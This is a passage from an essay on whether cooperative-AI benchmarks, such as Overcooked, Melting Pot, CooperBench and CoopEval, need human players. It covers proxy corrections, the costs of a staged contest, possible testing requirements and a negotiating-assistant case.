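- The matched sessions and the other proxy runs have the same mix of kitchens, starting positions and player skill. If people play only in easy kitchens but the proxy plays in all of them, the correction may not apply to the hard ones.
- The participants resemble the people the benchmark makes claims about. Sessions with students can't correct a proxy for how older people play.
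- The same version of the proxy makes all the predictions, and it has not trained on the matched sessions. Otherwise it may predict those sessions unusually well, and the correction will be too small.
- The analysis allows for repeated play. Six games by one person provide less information than one game by each of six people.
- Missing sessions are missing by chance. If frustrated players quit and the organisers discard their games, the remaining sessions will make the agent look better than it is.

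Reusing corrections from earlier agents can also produce a wrong estimate. Suppose people have played 580 sessions with ten old agents and scored 15 points more than the proxy predicted, because they step aside when an agent blocks their way. A new agent averages 80 points with the proxy, so the organisers add 15 and estimate that it would score 95 with people. But this agent relies on a convention that the proxy follows and people don't. It scores only 60 with people, so the estimate is 35 points too high.

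More sessions with the old agents would make the estimate look more precise without reducing this error. If the human-minus-proxy differences have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of the pooled correction is only about 1.7 points.

In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) show that pooled corrections are biased whenever the gap between the proxy and people differs between tasks. They use data from other tasks to adjust the proxy's predictions, then correct these with human data from the task itself. In a benchmark, every finalist therefore needs its own sessions with people. *Large Language Models* (2024) similarly concludes that researchers should use simulated subjects to amplify human data, but not to replace it completely.

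### Mixed groups in games with many players

In a game for many players, organisers can save money by having one or two people join artificial players. Suppose an eight-player version of Clean Up has five focal and three background players. The entry under test controls the focal players, a person takes one background seat, and bots or human proxies take the other two.

A game with one person costs a third as much in player pay as one with three. It is also easier to arrange, because the person can start right away without waiting for two others to come online. If one of three people loses their connection, the whole game may be wasted.

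A group with only one person can show how that person gets on with the entry, but not how people would act together. Three people might agree to take turns cleaning the river, or all stop cleaning in protest if the agents never help. A lone person can't coordinate like this with bots that ignore them. With two people, the organisers can see some of these reactions, but they should count each game as one observation, since both people experience the same events.

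Mixed groups like this one also can't show how an agent would fit into a mostly human group. That requires the opposite mix, as in Bakhtin and colleagues' Diplomacy tournament, where each game had six people and one agent. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) mentions a similar test of the poker program Pluribus, which played with five people at a time.

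The organisers must report people's returns separately, because Melting Pot's official score leaves out all background players. Even their average could hide a person's low return. If the two bots earn 14 points each and the person earns 2, the average is 10, the same as if all three had earned 10.

For comparison, the organisers can have the same person play in the same seat while a reference agent controls the focal players. They would also need games where the person plays alone or only with other people, to show whether the person would be better off without any agents.

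### A benchmark with 40 entries

Suppose a benchmark for a two-player cooking game has ten kitchens and receives 40 entries. Each soup is worth 20 points. The organisers already have a reference agent and three human proxies, based on recordings of beginners, occasional players and experts. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, each human participant plays six games and earns $11.

The organisers first run a pilot in which 20 people play with the reference agent and five older agents. It suggests that the difference between one person's scores with two agents has a standard deviation of about 40 points. Before the contest starts, they publish this plan:

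| Stage | Entries | Test | People recruited | Pay | Rule for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | None | Six existing agents | 20 | $220 | None |
| Agents | 40 | 10,000 games per entry with 20 agents | 0 | $0 | The best 15 go on |
| Proxies | 15 | 6,000 games per entry with three proxies | 0 | $0 | The best 5 become finalists |
| People | 5 finalists and 10 random rejects | Three batches of five entries and the reference agent | 243 | $2,673 | A reject goes on if it beats the lowest finalist |
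| Confirmation, if needed | The best such reject and the top 4 finalists | One batch with the reference agent | 81 | $891 | Final ranking |

Each batch needs 58 people to detect a difference of one soup between an entry and the reference agent, after correcting for 15 comparisons. The organisers recruit 81 because they expect to discard data from more than a quarter of them, as happened in the TALENTS study.

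The five finalists are in the same batch, so the same people play with all of them. The ten rejects fill the other two batches and come from the 25 entries eliminated in the first stage and the 10 eliminated in the second. The organisers recruit for all three batches at the same time and assign people to batches at random. They compare entries from different batches by each entry's lead over the reference agent.

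Suppose the finalists lead the reference agent by 50, 46, 30, 24 and 12 points. Nine of the rejects do worse than all five finalists, but Entry 27, the agent that waits for its partner, leads by 33 points. It came 34th in the games with other agents. In the confirmation batch, a new group of people plays with Entry 27 and the top four finalists. Entry 27 leads the reference agent by 31 points, and the finalists lead by 52, 47, 29 and 25.

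The organisers use the tuned correction for the final ranking. In the pilot, the correlation between human and predicted differences was 0.5, which would reduce the number of people needed per batch from 58 to 44. But the pilot had only 20 people, and the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the organisers keep all 58 and use the correction to make the results more precise. If the correlation is 0.5 again, the test can separate two entries that are at least about 13 points apart, instead of 15. The top two finalists tie for first place, and Entry 27 ties for third with the other two.

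One of the ten sampled rejects belonged among the finalists, so the best estimate is that three or four of all 35 rejects did. The organisers publish the 95% interval, 1 to 13, with the ranking. If none of the ten had belonged there, they could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, that eight or more of the 35 did. They had also promised that if at least two of the ten belonged, they would test the other 25 in further confirmation batches, which would have cost another $4,455.

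The whole contest costs $3,784 in pay. Having people play with all 40 entries would cost about $8,200, because more comparisons require more people per batch. The organisers could easily spend the $4,400 saved if they had to build the proxies first, so a benchmark of this size might do better to test every entry with people. With 400 entries, testing them all with people would cost over $100,000, while the staged contest could still have five finalists and ten randomly chosen rejects.

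## What a requirement could say, and the objections to it

The organisers of the contest with 40 entries themselves chose which agents people would play with. A requirement would settle that question for many benchmarks at once, so its wording and who checks that teams comply matter a lot. The requirement could take four main forms.

| Rule | What it requires | Who could enforce it | How a team could comply and miss the purpose |
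|---|---|---|---|
| Every-entry rule | People play with every entry | A contest that runs its own final games, or a funder that pays for them | Test with three colleagues who know how the agent plays |
| Claims rule | People play with an agent before anyone claims that it cooperates with people | A conference, through its reviewers, or a leaderboard, through its labels | Remove the claim from the results but leave it in the title |
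| Proxy rule | A validated human proxy can take the place of people | A leaderboard that runs the proxy on its own server | Pick the proxy that suits the agent, or cite a validation with five old agents |
| Disclosure rule | Every score appears with a description of the co-players | Anyone who publishes scores | Write "diverse partners" and leave the details to an appendix |

The every-entry rule can be enforced only by someone who controls the test. Contest organisers control it, but conference reviewers see only the finished paper. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) comes closest to this rule, but it recommends only that researchers make more use of tests in which people and AI solve tasks together. The project's web page (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI should not be an imitation game*) mentions "bring-your-own-human" as one way to find players, which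 could let a team bring someone who has practised with its agent for weeks. Organisers can prevent this by recruiting the players themselves and setting the amount of practice.

To apply the claims rule, a conference has to define what counts as a claim. The title, the abstract and any press release should count, because many readers see nothing else. Claims should also be no broader than the test supports. For example, results from students in two kitchens don't support a claim about people in general.

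The proxy rule works only if the benchmark's designers choose the proxy and specify what kind of validation they accept. Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi proxies run on a private server, which is the right arrangement. But the main evidence for them is how well they predict recorded moves, so they would not yet satisfy a rule that requires proxies to produce the same ranking of agents as testing with people.

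Disclosure takes almost no effort, but it has to be where readers will see it. Kang and colleagues describe their test with people in an appendix, which is normal for a paper but doesn't help someone looking at a leaderboard. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab page has a usable list of what to report: who took part and what training they had, what the person and the model could see and do, and how the task was scored, including any limits on time and computing.

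### The argument that benchmarks steer development

The main argument for requiring human players is that developers build what benchmarks reward. Kulveit and colleagues argue that tests of AI systems working alone steer developers towards systems that replace people. Such tests mostly reward confident answers and give little credit to a system that asks a clarifying question, admits uncertainty or helps its partner learn. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others in which a model that was more accurate on its own could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people found the more complex model hard to predict.

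Haupt and Brynjolfsson make a similar argument, and their project page expresses a team's performance as a production function:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Here Y is the team's performance with model i, K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes of human time. Suppose a person alone in a kitchen scores 60 points, so f(0, L) = 60. The agent alone scores 100, and together they score 110. The agent adds 50 points to the person's score, but the person adds only 10 to the agent's. The team score alone would not show that the agent does almost as well without a partner.

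A comparison of this kind can produce results that no solo test could. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had teams check whether social science findings could be reproduced. The AI-assisted teams did better than the teams led by AI, but no better than the teams without it.

Both position papers are mainly about benchmarks in which the AI has no partner. Their argument applies less directly to agent-only cooperation benchmarks, which already reward an agent for paying attention to others. But these benchmarks may steer developers towards agents that work well with other agents rather than with people. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, for example, the winning team wrote a recognition routine that no human player would have known.

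### How good the evidence for steering is

Researchers do converge on the same benchmarks. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, found that machine learning research concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found a sharp rise since 2023 in papers that use MATH, MMLU and GSM8K, three tests for language models. But these findings only show what researchers use, and language models would have attracted attention whatever the tests looked like.

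Regular testing can also change how people work. Kenneth Church, a language researcher, recalled that when American funders introduced shared tests for speech and language technology, researchers at first objected to two tests a year but later tested themselves every hour.

It is harder to establish whether benchmarks change which methods survive. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews an argument by Koch and Peterson that narrow benchmarks helped deep learning displace other approaches, such as support vector machines, after about 2014. They argue that when researchers get into good journals by achieving top scores, small improvements to a proven method are the safest choice. But deep learning also worked very well, which may explain its rise, and researchers can't test whether it would have displaced the other approaches under different benchmarks.

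The most relevant evidence comes from Overcooked, which hundreds of papers have used to study coordination with strangers. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, argue that much of this work studied a different problem. They first played with some published agents through a web page. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. The agents seemed lost in an unfamiliar situation rather than following the wrong convention.

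To test this, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately by ordinary self-play. They trained ten more that started each game from a position saved from games between different agents. The second group still never trained with unfamiliar partners, so they could not have learned those partners' conventions. The table shows how many points each group lost when its agents played with one another instead of with copies of themselves.

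| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Varied starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

The change in Forced Coordination is striking, but in Coordination Ring 71 of the 118 points remain. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing this kind of coordination, but that conclusion seems too strong for Coordination Ring. Still, two of the five kitchens hardly test coordination with strangers, and researchers used them for years.

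This case supports both sides. A few games with a person exposed a weakness that the scores didn't show. But requiring human players can't fix a badly chosen task. Overcooked researchers had been testing with people since 2019, and the field still relied on a game with these faults.

There is good evidence that benchmarks attract effort. It is plausible that adding human players would lead to agents that are better for people, but this is untested, and no study has compared a field that requires human players with a similar one that doesn't. A strict rule could also drive teams away. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that where several benchmarks coexist, researchers may pick those on which their models do best. A benchmark without human players would be an easy one to pick.

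### Objections about cost, noise and participants

Kulveit and colleagues accept that tests with people slow research down, but they reply that most versions of a system don't need such a test, which is the point of their three tiers. Shared software also helps. *CooT* (2025), a method for adapting to a partner during play, built its human test on the ZSC-Eval platform instead of on new software. This answers the objection for the claims rule, which applies once, when a paper or product is ready, but not for an every-entry rule on a leaderboard that accepts new agents daily.

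A second worry is that groups with little money will drop out. Player pay for a small study is modest, and came to about 800 dollars for six methods in Zhang and colleagues' study. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tested three training methods with 30 people, nearly all in person, in sessions of about an hour. Many university groups could run a study of that size. However, an independent researcher may have no ethics committee to apply to, and spending less would not solve that. The objection therefore holds against a rule that makes each team run its own test, but it largely disappears if the organisers run the sessions under their own ethics approval and a funder pays.

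Human results are also hard to repeat. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) proposes that the field stop expecting fixed tests that anyone can rerun exactly, partly because test material leaks into training data, and rely on repeatable procedures instead. A benchmark with people could do this by recruiting a new group in the same way each year. The analysis can remove some of the noise too. Simmons and colleagues plan to use a model in which, in simplified form,

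yᵢⱼ = μ + aⱼ + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is person i's score with agent j, μ is the overall average, aⱼ is the agent's effect, bᵢ is the person's general level and εᵢⱼ is everything else. Separating out bᵢ means an agent gets no credit for being paired with a skilled player.

These replies are only partly convincing. Two groups of participants ranked four types of Overcooked agent in almost opposite orders in the Counter Circuit layout. The agents were trained separately, but evidently a repeatable procedure doesn't guarantee a repeatable ranking. Kulveit and colleagues suggest treating human variety as part of the test, because a good agent should adapt to different partners. That is reasonable as long as the benchmark reports both an agent's average score and how its score varies between people.

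Participants are often a poor sample of the people an agent will meet. In the *CooT* study, 27 of the 36 were men. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which examined whether explanations help people play with an agent, had 25 men and 13 women, aged 19 to 43 and mostly around 25. Zhang and colleagues did better, with a small majority of women and a wider range of ages, although half the participants were under 29. Kulveit and colleagues consider skill at working with AI an especially important difference between participants, but few recruitment forms include a question about it. An unrepresentative sample is a reason to narrow the claim, but not much of a reason to skip human testing, since a population of bots is no more representative.

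Finally, some machine learning researchers would say that this is human-computer interaction research and belongs in that field. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the field's methods, such as interviews and trained observers, don't scale to a leaderboard with hundreds of remote submissions, and that finding cheaper measures is a machine learning problem. A simpler reply is that a paper claiming its agent works well with people needs evidence for that claim, whichever field the research belongs to.

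### Agents that never meet people

The strongest objection is that developers build some agents to work only with other agents. Testing these agents with human players would add cost and noise and measure something nobody needs to know. Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much researchers can learn without human players.

*CooperBench* has 652 programming tasks. Each gives two agents different features to add to the same software. The agents work on separate copies and can send each other messages. The benchmark then merges their code and runs the tests for both features. Eight of the researchers, all with software engineering experience, wrote the features and checked that they were compatible.

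Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. Messages between agents reduced the number of conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise success. Agents agreed on who would edit which lines without discussing what the code should do. In 50 failures that researchers examined by hand, the most common cause, at 42%, was that an agent had been told its partner's plan but didn't take it into account.

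A company whose agents merge code overnight needs this information, and a human player would add nothing to it. But the paper's subtitle is "Why Coding Agents Cannot be Your Teammates Yet", and "your" presumably means a person's. A human teammate might repeat a question that the agent had ignored, or notice that it was about to overwrite their work. Under the claims rule, the results could stand, but the subtitle's claim would require a test with people. Such tests are possible in programming. *CentaurEval* (2025), for example, compares people alone, AI alone and the two together.

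*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, games where each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets nothing. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, then added arrangements that can make cooperation in a player's own interest.

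One such arrangement is a contract. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects must give the other 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 points for cooperating. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 1.5, while defecting earns 1 because the two transfers cancel. A selfish player should therefore cooperate whatever the other does.

The table shows the models' average results on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually become more common.

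| Arrangement | Mixed population | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation: new partners each round, who can see a player's record | 0.32 | Not available |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | Not available |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

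These results are useful for designing a marketplace for software agents, but they would be a poor guide to one that also has human traders. Reputation worked much less well than repeated play for the models, but Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, with a somewhat different game, which suggests that people give more when the reward comes from someone other than the person they helped.

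The objection therefore shows that the every-entry rule should not apply to all benchmarks. It does not affect the claims rule, because an agent that never meets people can score highly without anyone making a claim about people.

### People who are affected but don't play

Agents that never meet people can still affect them. In another of Tewolde and colleagues' games, two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars, and a player who undercuts the other gains at the other's expense. Selfish play drives both prices down to 2 dollars, while both players naming 5 dollars counts as full cooperation.

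Suppose the players are pricing agents for two rival shops, and 100 customers each buy one item. The customers pay 200 dollars in total if the agents undercut each other and 500 dollars if the agents cooperate perfectly. The cooperation score rises from 0 to 1 between the two cases, but it doesn't count the extra 300 dollars the customers pay.

Melting Pot's background return would not catch this either, because it covers only those who play. People who are affected but don't play need a separate measure, which is their outcome with these agents minus their outcome under a stated alternative, such as ordinary competition. In the example, it is −300 dollars. The organisers can usually calculate it from the record of prices, without human players. They need people, or a good model of them, only if those affected can respond, for instance by shopping elsewhere.

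In *CooperBench*, the people affected are those who use and maintain the software. The tests check that both features work, which is part of what users want. A maintainer might also care how long the merged code takes to read, and the organisers could measure that by giving a sample to programmers who took no part in the task.

### A new training algorithm

Suppose a university group compares a new way to train Overcooked agents with four older methods and a dozen variants of the new method. The every-entry rule would waste people's time by requiring them to play with all 17, most of which exist only to show which part of the new method matters.

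Under the claims rule, the group can publish cross-play results without human players if it presents them as such. To put "human-AI coordination" in the title, it must have people play with the main method and its strongest rivals. This is already common practice. In one of the field's more demanding comparisons, *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) had 40 people recruited online each play six rounds, using only the hardest kitchens. Simmons and colleagues took the other option the rule allows, reporting cross-play results before their study with people.

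The proxy rule works poorly in this case if the group trains its agents with models that imitate human players, because the agents may do better with a similar proxy than with people. The disclosure requirement should apply whatever the group claims, and should cover whether the test partners were made by the same method as the training partners.

### A public contest

The every-entry rule works best in a contest, because the organisers choose the players and every team faces the same ones. With several hundred entries, that rule becomes too expensive and the claims rule is more practical. The three-stage protocol satisfies the claims rule if the prize is for the best partner for people. Organisers who award the prize for the best score with other agents can skip the human stage, but they shouldn't announce the winner as a good partner for people.

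Under the proxy rule, the contest could award the prize without human players, but prize money would give teams a strong reason to tune their agents to the proxy.

Full disclosure also lets teams in a contest train for the co-players if the organisers describe them in detail beforehand. The organisers can avoid this by announcing only the kinds of co-player at the start and publishing the details with the results. They should also report how far each entry got alongside its score, so that readers don't mistake an agent rejected in the first round for one that people disliked.

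### An assistant that negotiates with customers

Suppose a phone company plans to let an assistant negotiate contract prices with its customers. Conferences, contests and leaderboards couldn't enforce a testing requirement on the company, and funders might not be able to either, since the company may not need outside money. A regulator could enforce the requirement instead, or the company could do so through the purchase contract if it is buying the assistant from a supplier.

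Under the claims rule, a company that says nothing in public about how its assistant treats people would not have to test it with anyone, although thousands of customers would soon be dealing with it. To close this gap, deployment has to count as a claim for a product like this. The every-entry rule would then require almost the same testing, since there is only one entry, but it would also require a new test when the company changes the model.

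Simulated customers aren't an adequate substitute for people because they tend to be too agreeable for a realistic test of negotiation, though the company could use them to find obvious failures first. Disclosure alone would do little for customers, who are unlikely to read a description of the test and may have no other supplier.

The test should also record what customers end up with, not just how many reach a deal. Suppose the company's human staff reach a deal in 85% of calls at an average of 34 dollars a month, and the assistant does so in 95% of calls at 37 dollars. The assistant scores higher on the number of deals, but customers who would have reached a deal anyway pay 3 dollars more on average, unless the extra deals account for the higher price. The company can find out by assigning similar customers at random to the staff or the assistant and comparing the results for each group,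 including customers who leave without a deal.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab page suggests comparisons of this kind in live products. It would be safer to test a negotiator first with paid participants who keep part of what they save, because a real customer could sign a bad contract before the company notices the problem. The company should also track the prices paid by customers who never negotiate, in case those prices rise to cover the discounts of those who do.
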